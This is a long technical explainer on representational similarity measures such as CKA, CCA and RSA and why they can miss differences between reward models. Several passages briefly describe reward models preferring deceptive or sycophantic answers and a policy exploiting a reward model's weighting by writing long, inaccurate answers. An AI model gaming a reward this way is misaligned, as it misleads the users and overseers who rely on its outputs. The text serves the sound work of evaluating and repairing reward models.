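In the four-response example, all three matrices are zero except on the diagonal. XᵀX has the entries 2 and 2, YᵀY has 8 and 2, and XᵀY has 4 and 2. The numerator is 16 + 4 = 20 and the denominator is √8 × √68 = 23.3, so CKA is 0.86.

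Rotating one model's hidden states does not change CKA. Multiplying them all by the same number does not change it either, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Stretching them along a single direction changes it, which is why the example scores less than 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula to show how CKA is related to CCA. Each model's hidden states have principal directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. Let uᵢ be the list of positions that the texts take along direction i of the first model, scaled to length one, and let λᵢ be the variance along it. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second model. Then

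CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

Without the variances, the sum in CKA's numerator would equal CCA's sum of squared correlations. CKA multiplies each term by the variances in both models, so a pair of directions with a hundredth of the variance in each model counts for a ten-thousandth as much. The two models that share one neuron with a variance of 100 and differ in one with a variance of 1 have a CKA of 0.9999. Even if the reward depended mainly on the second neuron, the difference would barely affect the CKA score.

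This version is linear CKA. Researchers can replace the inner product with another measure of similarity between two rows, called a kernel. They often use the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the rows. It is close to 1 for nearby rows and almost 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ determines what counts as near. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that with a small bandwidth, CKA mostly reflects whether the two models have the same local neighbourhoods. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF kernels in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear one. A debiased version of CKA corrects for the inflated scores that ordinary CKA gives when there are few texts and many neurons.

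Statisticians have known linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that it is also closely related to RSA. To get from RSA to linear CKA, one starts with the table of squared distances between texts, subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole table. The result is −2 times the matrix of inner products between the texts' centred activation vectors, so the cosine similarity of two such tables is linear CKA.

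In the second model, this step turns the distance of 16 between A and B into 8, the 4 between C and D into 2, and the four distances of 5 into 0. In the first model, the distances of 4 become 2 and the distances of 2 become 0. The cosine similarity of the adjusted tables is 0.86. Ordinary RSA gave 0.56 because a Pearson correlation subtracts the same average from every distance, without adjusting for texts that are far from everything else. Distances that share a text are statistically related. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) shows that correcting for this before taking the cosine similarity also produces linear CKA, if the measurement noise is independent and equally large everywhere.

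### Why the scores disagree

Linear regression and orthogonal Procrustes often appear alongside these measures. Linear regression predicts one model's hidden states from the other's and reports the share of variance explained. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one model's hidden states to fit the other's as closely as possible and reports the remaining distance, so 0 means a perfect match. The two hidden-state tables must have the same number of columns unless the distance is calculated with a formula that avoids the rotation. The table gives all these measures for the four responses.

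| Measure | Result | Changes to a model's hidden states that it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1.00 | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Linear regression | 1.00 | Rotation and uniform scaling; for the predicting model, any invertible linear map |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| RSA, cosine distance | 1.00 | Rotation and the length of each row |
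| RSA, squared distance, Pearson | 0.56 | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| RSA, squared distance, Spearman | 0.00 | Rotation, uniform scaling and anything else that keeps the distances in order |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (a distance) | 1.41 | Rotation |

These results are all correct, because each row measures a different kind of similarity. If the mean CCA is 1, a linear map can convert either model's hidden states into the other's. A high linear CKA means that the directions with the most variance arrange the texts in much the same way in both models. A high RSA means that texts that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. If one study reports that two reward models are 95 per cent similar by CCA and another reports 60 per cent by RSA, the findings may be compatible.

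The scores are also on different scales. If the second model put A and B further and further apart, mean CCA would stay at 1.00, linear CKA would fall towards 0.71 but no lower, and RSA with squared distances and Pearson correlation would fall towards 0.38. To interpret a CKA of 0.71, a researcher therefore needs reference points, such as the score for two reward models that differ only in their random seed.

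In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that the choice of measure matters less when the task is hard. Two networks are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one's activations into the other's, and strongly aligned if their individual neurons match up to a change of scale. The paper proves that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, and the task requires at least m of the d neurons in the first of those layers, then at least a fraction m/d of the neurons match individually. If the task requires all d neurons, they all match, so weak and strong alignment coincide.

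Reward models are probably far from that case. They have billions of parameters and produce a single number, and the proofs concern networks with a simpler design than a language model's. Even strong alignment would not guarantee that the measures agree. In the four-response example, each neuron in the second model is a rescaled copy of one in the first, but the scores still range from 0 to 1 depending on the measure.

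### Heat maps and the test that made CKA popular

Two networks may have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compute a similarity score for every layer of one model paired with every layer of the other, and display the scores as a grid of colours. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 scores. If the models process text in similar stages, in the same order, each layer is most similar to its counterpart, and the grid has a bright diagonal.

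Raghu and colleagues used such heat maps to follow training. They compared each layer at various stages with every layer of the finished network, and found that layers near the input broadly settled into their final form first. Kornblith and colleagues used them to find wasted layers. They built image classifiers with 10, 18, 34 and 66 layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9 per cent with 10 layers to 94.8 per cent with 18, then fell to 91.3 per cent with 66. The 66-layer network's heat map showed that more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last one. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers were adding nothing.

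There is more than one way to reduce a grid of layer-by-layer similarities to one score. Potter and colleagues mostly averaged all the entries, which gives Microsoft's Phi-4 a similarity of only 0.92 with itself because its early layers differ from its late ones. They also tried matching each layer with the most similar layer in the other model and averaging only those scores, which gives 1 for identical models. The lowest-scoring pair, two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, had a similarity of 0.11 by the first method and 0.29 by the second. For two reward models built from the same checkpoint, a researcher can avoid averaging by comparing each layer with its counterpart and reporting the scores separately.

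Much of CKA's popularity comes from a test that Kornblith and colleagues devised. They trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. A sensible measure should match corresponding layers, since the copies had the same design and training data. Each copy had nine layers to choose from, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

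Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression. Mean CCA did far worse than chance. None of the other variance cut-offs tried for SVCCA made the corresponding layers stand out. CKA also matched layers sensibly between networks with different designs, where the other measures failed.

The results were quite different when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on Transformers, the type of network that language models and reward models use. They trained ten translation models and compared the 12 parts of each model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. Guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. It has two columns for the Transformers because the results depended on where in each part the activations were recorded. A residual connection adds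 a part's input back to its output, and researchers usually record the sum as a language model's hidden state.

| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers, after normalisation | Transformers, after the residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 90.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 73.6 |
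| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 × median distance) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 98.1 |

Every measure did better than guessing on the Transformers, and linear CKA was among the weaker ones. CCA probably benefited from the amount of data, since the researchers treated each of 75,804 tokens as a separate row, far more rows than the models had neurons. CKA picked up a consistent difference in scale between two kinds of layer that CCA missed.

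Reward-model comparisons usually have one row per response and thousands of neurons, so CCA is often unusable and CKA is the practical choice. The test on Transformers gives no reason to prefer linear CKA to the RBF version, which researchers can run on the same hidden states with little extra computation. That test is also easier than comparing reward models. Kornblith and colleagues checked whether a measure could tell one layer from another in networks trained in the same way. Someone comparing two reward models already knows which layers correspond and needs a measure that detects the much smaller differences between them, including any that affect the score.

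## Why similar activations can carry different rewards

RSA, CCA and CKA compare how two models arrange a set of responses in their hidden states, taking many directions into account. A reward model's score depends on only one direction of its last hidden state, the reward direction w. Two reward models can therefore look almost identical by these measures and still reward different things. They can also give identical rewards even when the measures show them as unrelated.

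### One network with two heads

A reward model with head w and a copy with head −w have the same hidden states in every layer, so CKA, CCA and RSA all equal 1. But the copy ranks every set of responses in reverse order, and a policy trained on it would learn to write the responses that the original scores lowest.

A labelling mistake could produce such a pair. Suppose a developer trains two reward models from the same checkpoint with the same settings and both heads starting at zero, but swaps the chosen and rejected responses for one of them. The loss depends on w·(h⁺ − h⁻), which stays the same if the labels and the sign of w both flip. Each training step therefore changes the two networks identically and the two heads in opposite directions, so the hidden states stay identical.

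Many other heads could be attached to the same network. If the hidden states of 1,000 responses are linearly independent, which is possible when each contains 4,096 numbers, then for any list of 1,000 scores there is a head that produces it. The resulting reward models all share the same hidden states, so the CKA between any two of them is 1.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) provides real pairs of this kind. It edits the heads of eight public reward models to make them harder to fool and leaves the rest of each network unchanged, so each edited model has a CKA of exactly 1 with its original. Yet RM-Mistral's accuracy rose from 44.4 to 65.1 per cent on the hard questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety.

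### How variance hides the reward

Separately trained reward models rarely have exactly the same hidden states, and a small difference in hidden states can produce a large difference in reward.

In a hypothetical example, two reward models score eight responses, four to a cooking question and four to a legal question. The four responses to each question cover every combination of accurate or inaccurate and polite or rude. Both models encode the topic along one direction, as +10 for cooking and −10 for law, so the variance along that direction is 100. Along a second direction, the first model encodes accuracy as +1 or −1, and the second model encodes politeness as +1 or −1, so the variance is 1. Each model's reward head uses only the second direction.

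The first model now rewards accuracy and the second rewards politeness. Their rewards are uncorrelated, and the second model gives a polite wrong answer the same score as a polite right one. The only direction they share is the topic, so

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999

CKA weights directions by their variances, so the topic counts 10,000 times as much as the features that determine the rewards, even though the reward models' heads give the topic no weight.

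CKA can also be low when two models give identical rewards. Suppose both models encode accuracy with a variance of 1, and both heads use only accuracy. The first model also encodes length with a variance of 100, and the second also encodes politeness with a variance of 100. If all three features are uncorrelated, the rewards are identical, but CKA is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

| | Reversed head | Same topic, different rewards | Same reward, different other features |
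|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rewards | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In these examples, CKA, SVCCA and PWCCA all fall as the rewards become more alike. Mean CCA ignores variance, but it is 0.50 for both the models with unrelated rewards and the models with identical rewards. In each case the models share one of their two directions, and CCA does not depend on which one the head uses.

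### Comparing responses to the same prompt

In the first example, topic distorted the CKA score because the comparison mixed responses to different prompts. The reward model's loss only compares responses to the same prompt, and the similarity measure can do the same. For each prompt, the researcher subtracts one response's hidden state from another's, or subtracts the average over all responses to that prompt from each response's hidden state. This removes any part of the hidden state that depends only on the prompt.

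In the cooking and legal example, this leaves accuracy in one model and politeness in the other. These features are uncorrelated, so CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0. The change does not help with the models that share a reward but differ in length and politeness. Those features vary between responses to the same prompt, so CKA stays at 0.0001. It also does not help with the reversed head, because the two models' hidden states are identical and so are their within-prompt differences.

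If each row is the preferred response's activations minus the rejected one's, CKA's usual centring step subtracts the average of those differences. That average is the part of the preference signal that all the pairs share, so centring removes some of what the researcher wants to compare. Subtracting the prompt's average avoids this, as does including each pair in both orders.

Pooling responses across prompts can be misleading, as work on length bias shows. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing correction that fits the relationship between length and reward across all prompts. Over five reward models, the correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.10 before the correction and 0.12 after it. Best-of-n sampling chooses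 among responses to one prompt, so it depends on this second correlation, which the correction didn't reduce. These figures are for scores, but the same problem can arise when hidden states are pooled.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain what CKA and CCA measure in terms of linear readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a model's activations, and a reward head is one example. Their argument has three steps:

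1. Choose a target z, which is a list with one number for each text.
2. For each model, fit the readout that best matches z, with a penalty to limit it.
3. Multiply the two readouts' outputs text by text and add up the products, which measures how well they agree.

If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the fitted outputs are proportional to XXᵀz for the first model and YYᵀz for the second. Linear CKA is the normalised average agreement between these outputs over random targets z, each of which assigns an independent number to each text. High-variance directions count for more because a readout can use them with small weights. If the penalty is instead on the variance of the output, it favours no direction, and the same procedure gives the average squared correlation from CCA.

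A CKA of 0.9999 therefore means that readouts fitted to random targets will agree closely on average. But a reward model has one readout with one purpose. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a comparison that tests a specific hypothesis could use a fixed target, and this works in both variance examples. In the cooking and legal example, if the target z is the accuracy label, the first model's readout recovers accuracy while the second's is zero for every response, so their agreement is zero. When both models encode accuracy, both readouts recover it and agree perfectly, however much the models differ in other ways.

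This fix multiplies each part of the target by the variance of the matching direction. If the accuracy labels had a correlation of 0.1 with the topic, the topic would contribute about ten times as much to the fitted output as accuracy, which is another reason to use within-prompt differences. A fixed target also does not detect the reversed head, because the fitted readouts replace the real heads. The method therefore shows whether both models contain the information, not how they use it.

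Even when two networks contain the same information, they may compute it differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers never intended RSA, CKA and Procrustes to show that two networks use the same mechanism.

### When equal rewards require similar hidden states

If two reward models give the same scores, it might seem that their hidden states should be similar. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when this is true for a network with two linear layers:

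hidden state = W₁x, output = W₂W₁x

W₂ corresponds to the reward head. Both can compensate for any invertible linear map of the hidden states, so almost any arrangement of the hidden states can produce the same output. To demonstrate this, the researchers found weights that solved a classification task and made the hidden states form a picture of an elephant when plotted together.

They also varied networks' weights at random while keeping performance on a task perfect. For networks free to encode irrelevant features, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The accuracy of linear regression from one network's hidden states to another's depended more on whether the networks encoded irrelevant features than on whether they computed the same function.

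The hidden states are much more constrained if the network keeps them and the output weights as small as possible. All such solutions to a task have the same inner products between hidden states, so RSA and CKA between them are stable. For a network with a single output, such as a reward model, the formulas become very simple. The hidden states lie on one line, and each one's position on the line is its score. With the scores centred,

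XXᵀ is proportional to ssᵀ

where s is the list of scores. CKA between two such models is the squared correlation between their rewards. It would be an excellent measure of reward similarity, except that squaring removes the sign, so a reversed head would still score 1.

The hidden states of real reward models are far from lying on one line. If they did, the difference between any two responses would have a cosine of 1 or −1 with the reward direction. Liu and colleagues measured this cosine for pairs in which the reward model had scored a deceptive response above an honest one. Even on these pairs, the average difference between the hidden states had a cosine of only 0.24 with the reward direction, averaged over the eight models. At a cosine of 0.24, about 6 per cent of the squared length of the difference lies along w.

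Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards the constrained solutions, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. A developer therefore can't conclude that two reward models have comparable hidden states just because both have high test accuracy.

The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden states of 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network's predicted labels did not change for any image in the training set.

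Yamins and Nayebi reach a more optimistic conclusion for networks that have no spare capacity and a hard task. They prove that if two such networks match at the last layer, up to a linear map and a constant shift, they also match in this way at every earlier layer. Under these conditions, very different internals would show that two networks compute different things.

Reward models have too much spare capacity to meet these conditions. The theorems also only constrain a network's internals given the function it computes, so they do not rule out two minimal networks with the same hidden states but heads that assign opposite rewards.

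Even networks whose neurons match one to one can have a CKA near zero. Suppose two networks have the same two uncorrelated neurons except for scale, with variances of 100 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 100 in the second. With suitable heads, the networks would give identical rewards, yet their CKA is (100 + 100)/10,001, or about 0.02.

### Evidence from language models

These examples show what can happen. Two studies of language models give some idea of how often similarity and behaviour actually come apart.

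Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions to models from eight families. They computed linear CKA between the hidden states at the last token of each problem, for all 91 pairs of 14 models. CKA averaged 0.897 on the hardest problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the easiest, which at least ten solved. Two larger models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed a similar gap. In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

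The comparison of answers is more relevant to reward models. High similarity in the middle layers did not indicate that two models would give the same answer. CKA was 0.951 on problems where their answers differed and 0.906 where they matched. It was highest, at 0.959, where both models were wrong.

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, from the hidden states, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This suggests that models process a problem similarly and diverge as they produce an answer. The exact size of the drop is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. A high score may also reflect little more than a shared architecture, since untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained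 models.

A further experiment tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66 per cent of the time on another model. This was slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome, which was right 62.9 per cent of the time. Deleting the directions that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers, or 5.5 per cent in a version with more problems. A reward model might likewise encode whether an answer is accurate but have a reward head that barely uses this information.

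Potter and colleagues found that similarity did predict behaviour. They had their 23 language models play eight games in all 276 pairings, including each model with itself. Four games tested cooperation and four tested creative writing. Their regression included separate terms for each model to account for some models being better players.

In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. The most similar pair made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar pair. More similar pairs also earned more in two bargaining games. But when they brainstormed together before writing, their stories, biographies and haiku were less varied, though no worse in quality.

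CKA was still the strongest predictor of cooperation in a regression that controlled for model family, size, tokeniser and whether a model was playing itself, but the effect was small. Going from the lowest similarity to the highest raised cooperation by 0.06 standard deviations.

The two studies are compatible if CKA measures average agreement over many readouts. Guessing a partner's word depends on thousands of associations between words, and a broad measure should detect whether two models share them. A reward is closer to the answer to a single question, and whether two models agree on that answer can depend on a few directions with little variance.

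Potter and colleagues also found the strongest effects in the first third of the layers, and the pairs they compared ranged from nearly unrelated to identical. Reward models built from one checkpoint start with the same early layers, so they would lack most of the variation that made CKA useful in the games.

### Using the reward direction

In the last layer, comparing only the part of the hidden state that affects the reward adds nothing to comparing scores, because projecting h onto w gives w·h, which is the score minus the constant b.

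The reward direction is more useful for splitting a score into parts. Let v be a direction of length one that represents some feature, such as length. If two responses have hidden states that differ by Δh, the feature contributes

(w·v) × (v·Δh)

to the difference in their scores. The first factor is how strongly the head rewards the feature, and the second is how much the responses differ in it.

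Two reward models can agree on ordinary responses while weighting features differently. Suppose one model adds 2 points if an answer is accurate and subtracts 2 if it isn't, then adds 1 point if it is long and subtracts 1 if it is short. The other model uses 1 point for accuracy and 2 for length. If accurate answers in the test data are always long and inaccurate ones always short, both models score accurate answers 3 and inaccurate ones −3, so their scores correlate perfectly. If a policy then learned to write long, inaccurate answers, the first model would score them −1 and the second +1. Comparing the two heads' sensitivity to length would have revealed this difference in advance.

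The direction v is hard to find. If length and accuracy always go together in the data, a researcher can't use it to separate their directions. The researcher could write pairs of answers that differ only in length, but could then score those pairs with both models without looking at their internals. Comparing internal representations has an advantage only if it finds directions that nobody thought to test, or if directions estimated from a few examples also work on very different responses.

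### Attaching one model's head to another

Stitching means connecting part of one network to part of another. To stitch the head of reward model A onto reward model B, a researcher records both models' last hidden states for the same responses and fits a linear map M from B's states to A's. A's head then scores the converted states. If these scores match A's own scores on new responses, B's hidden states contain the information A's head uses.

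Stitching gives sensible results in both variance examples. When one model encodes accuracy and the other encodes politeness, the map can recover the topic but not accuracy, so every stitched score is the same. When both encode accuracy, the map recovers it and the stitched scores are perfect, even though CKA is 0.0001.

If B differs from A only in having a reversed head, the map changes nothing, and A's head works perfectly on B's hidden states. Comparing the stitched scores with B's own then shows that B has the same information but uses it in the opposite way. Stitching can therefore show whether the models disagree because B lacks a feature that A rewards or because B's head weights that feature differently.

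In last-layer stitching, ordinary least squares fits each of A's neurons separately, so applying A's head to the fitted neurons gives exactly the same scores as predicting A's score directly from B's hidden states. The researcher can therefore skip the map, which would have nearly 17 million entries for two models with 4,096 neurons each, and fit 4,096 weights instead. In either case, they need new responses to test the fit, because a model with more neurons than responses can usually fit any scores perfectly. The new responses should also resemble a policy's output. If accuracy and length are correlated in the fitting data, the fitted weights may rely on length and fail on responses where accuracy and length are not correlated.

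At an earlier layer, stitching tests more than a linear readout does, because A's remaining layers have to process the converted states. The map must convert every token's hidden state, which is easiest if the models share a tokeniser. Potter and colleagues note that some researchers say stitching captures aspects of hidden states that CKA misses, but that it takes much more compute because the connecting layer has to be trained. According to Usama and Chang, earlier experiments stitched networks together successfully at early and middle layers but failed at late ones, so failure at a late layer is weak evidence that two reward models reward different things.

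### Comparing learned features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction tends to produce features that a person can describe, such as "computer code" or "an apology".

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed the later layers, and trained a head on the autoencoder's output with ordinary preference data. The reward is

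r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is the head's weight for it. For the eight-billion-parameter model, M is 65,536, but at most 192 features are active for any response. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. One responded to calculations and programming and had a positive weight. Changing the weights of some safety-related features shifted the rewards on a safety dataset and had little effect elsewhere.

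If two reward models used the same features, a developer could compare each feature's weight in the two models and look for features that only one model rewards. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison. Separately trained models do not automatically share features, so a developer would first have to match them, for instance by checking which features are active on the same responses. Autoencoders add noise to this matching, because two trained on the same hidden states can produce different lists of features.

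Marks, Abdullah and colleagues dealt with that problem in an early experiment on small Pythia language models. They trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each model and kept the features that pointed in nearly the same direction in both. They then compared a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to write positive film reviews. Of 50 features in the trained model, 21 had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the base model.

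The researchers were cautious about this result. They had no reason to expect a quarter of the base model's features to be about film reviews, and they suspected that GPT-4 had described the features that way because all the sample texts were film reviews. The experiment also compared a policy with its starting point, not two reward models.

### Which biases lie along a few directions

All of these methods work best when a bias corresponds to one direction or a handful of them. Fein and colleagues tested whether this is the case in five public reward models. For each bias, they collected pairs of examples with and without the feature and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other. They scaled the result to a direction p of length one and removed it from the last hidden state:

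h_new = h − (p·h)p

They also trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of examples, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. The table gives the range of results across the five models. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Bias | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
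| Expressions of uncertainty | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position of the answer in a list | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Agreeing with a wrong user or a right one | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Writing style of particular language models | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The results for length, uncertainty and position are mostly consistent with models encoding each feature along one direction. The 0.77 for length comes from the smallest Skywork model, which apparently encodes length along several directions. Removing the length direction reduced the average correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The removal worked on general chat prompts that the researchers had not used to find the direction.

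Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was much harder to remove. The classifiers could barely distinguish agreement with a user's wrong answer from agreement with a right one, so removing a general agreement direction reduces both. On one set of questions, removing this direction reduced how often a Skywork model sided with a user's wrong answer from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But it also reduced how often a correct user steered the model away from a mistake, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent.

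Fein and colleagues also describe sensitivity to writing style as too complex for a linear fix. Their classifier results support this less clearly, because removing one direction brought accuracy close to chance for most of the models.

HARVE makes the same kind of edit in a different place. Removing p from the hidden state changes the score to

w·h − (w·p)(p·h) = (w − (w·p)p)·h

so it has the same effect as removing p from the head. What differs is how Liu and colleagues choose the directions. They built 1,203 pairs of good and deceptive responses covering 13 kinds of deception, such as citing fake authorities or dropping necessary caveats. For each reward model, they took the three or four kinds of legal and policy deception it handled worst, found the training pairs on which it preferred the deceptive response, and averaged the differences in hidden states. This gave one direction for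 each kind. With P as the projection onto all of these directions, the new head is

w_new = w − αPw

On new pairs of the targeted kinds, the reward model preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on average, compared with about 7 points for the better of two fine-tuning methods. The paper reports improvements on the other kinds of deception for all eight models, but its results show small declines, of up to 1.9 points, for three of them.

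Setting α to 1 would stop the chosen directions from affecting the head's score. The researchers chose a larger value for every model, from 1.1 to 2.5. At 2.5, the new head penalises each direction 1.5 times as strongly as the old one rewarded it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from penalising features common in deceptive answers, which could also lower the scores of honest answers that share them.

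No single familiar feature accounted for the deception directions. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short good answers, and its average cosine with the deception directions was 0.40. Removing only the style direction lowered performance on the targeted kinds by 0.8 points on average. Removing the deception directions without their style component raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the complete directions raised it by 16.7. A researcher who compared two reward models only on style or length would have missed most of what made these models easy to fool.

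## Known failure modes of the similarity measures

Similarity scores can also mislead for reasons that don't involve the reward head, making unrelated models look alike or nearly identical models look different. Researchers found most of these faults in image classifiers, brain recordings and small language models, but the faults can affect reward models too because they come from the formulas and the shape of the data.

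### Too few responses for the number of neurons

CKA compares two tables of inner products between texts. The diagonal of each table holds each text's inner product with itself, which is always positive. When the hidden states have many more neurons than there are texts, the inner products between unrelated texts become small next to the diagonal. Both tables are then nearly diagonal, so CKA is high even if the models have nothing in common.

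Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA climbed as the other table got wider. They also quote an approximation for the size of the effect. If both models have p neurons and the researcher uses n texts, it simplifies to

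CKA of unrelated activations ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

| Number of responses | CKA by chance, 4,096 neurons | CKA by chance, 8,192 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

These figures are a worst case, because the approximation assumes that the activations vary equally in every direction. Real hidden states have most of their variance in fewer directions, which makes the inflation smaller. The inflation still grows with width, so two large reward models may look more alike than two small ones just because they are wider.

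Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people viewing the same images, then shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the brain's response to a different one. Shuffling should destroy any real similarity. For MEG recordings, which measure the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, ordinary CKA was the same before and after shuffling.

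The remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal. Let K be the first model's table of inner products with its diagonal set to zero, and L the same for the second model. Let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows, and S_K and S_L the sums of all their entries. Then

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S_K·S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L))

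The second and third terms of H perform the centring. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed near zero for random tables and shuffled recordings. It was also near zero for the unshuffled MEG recordings, so their high ordinary CKA scores had come entirely from the bias. Only the fMRI recordings, which track blood flow, kept a small positive score.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

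Debiased CKA still has some bias. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many random samples equals the true value. H is unbiased, but debiased CKA divides one such estimate by the square root of two others, and the result need not be. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend no measure over all others, but they show that a closely related distance is easier to estimate:

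CKD² = H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2·H(K, L)

The researcher first divides each table by the number of neurons in its model. The paper adds a correction for neuroscience, where an electrode array records only a sample of the neurons. Someone who records a whole layer of a reward model can treat the neurons as fixed and use the formula without this correction.

Xiong and colleagues also proved a bound on the variance of the fully corrected estimate:

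variance < C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q

for n inputs and models with p and q sampled neurons. The variety of possible inputs does not appear in ε, so comparing models on something as open-ended as chatbot responses need not require an astronomical number of them. The bound also tightens as the two models become more alike, which suits reward models that share a checkpoint. But C depends on the fourth power of the activations, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for a network with a few enormous ones.

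CKD also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Researchers can therefore use it to map many reward models at once, which CKA does not properly support. But CKD depends on scale. Doubling every hidden state in one model quadruples its inner products and changes the distance, while CKA stays the same. Rescaling both tables to a common size would fix this but would also bring back the ratio that makes CKA hard to estimate.

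### Outliers and groups that move

A single unusual text can dominate linear CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much. Take a table of centred hidden states, make a copy, and move some of the copy's rows a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √D

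where ρ is the share of rows that stay put, m is the average of those rows, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the rows. D is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. It measures how many directions the data effectively use.

Because of centring, moving one response away from all the others has the same effect as moving all the others away from it, so ρ is 1/n. With 1,000 responses, a D of 50, and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the average, the limit is 0.007, so a single outlier can lower the CKA of two otherwise identical tables from 1 to almost 0.

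Davari and colleagues confirmed this on 10,000 images, using the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Moving one image's representation far enough lowered CKA sharply. They also moved the representations of a whole class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell close to 0, although one linear classifier could still label both the original and moved representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

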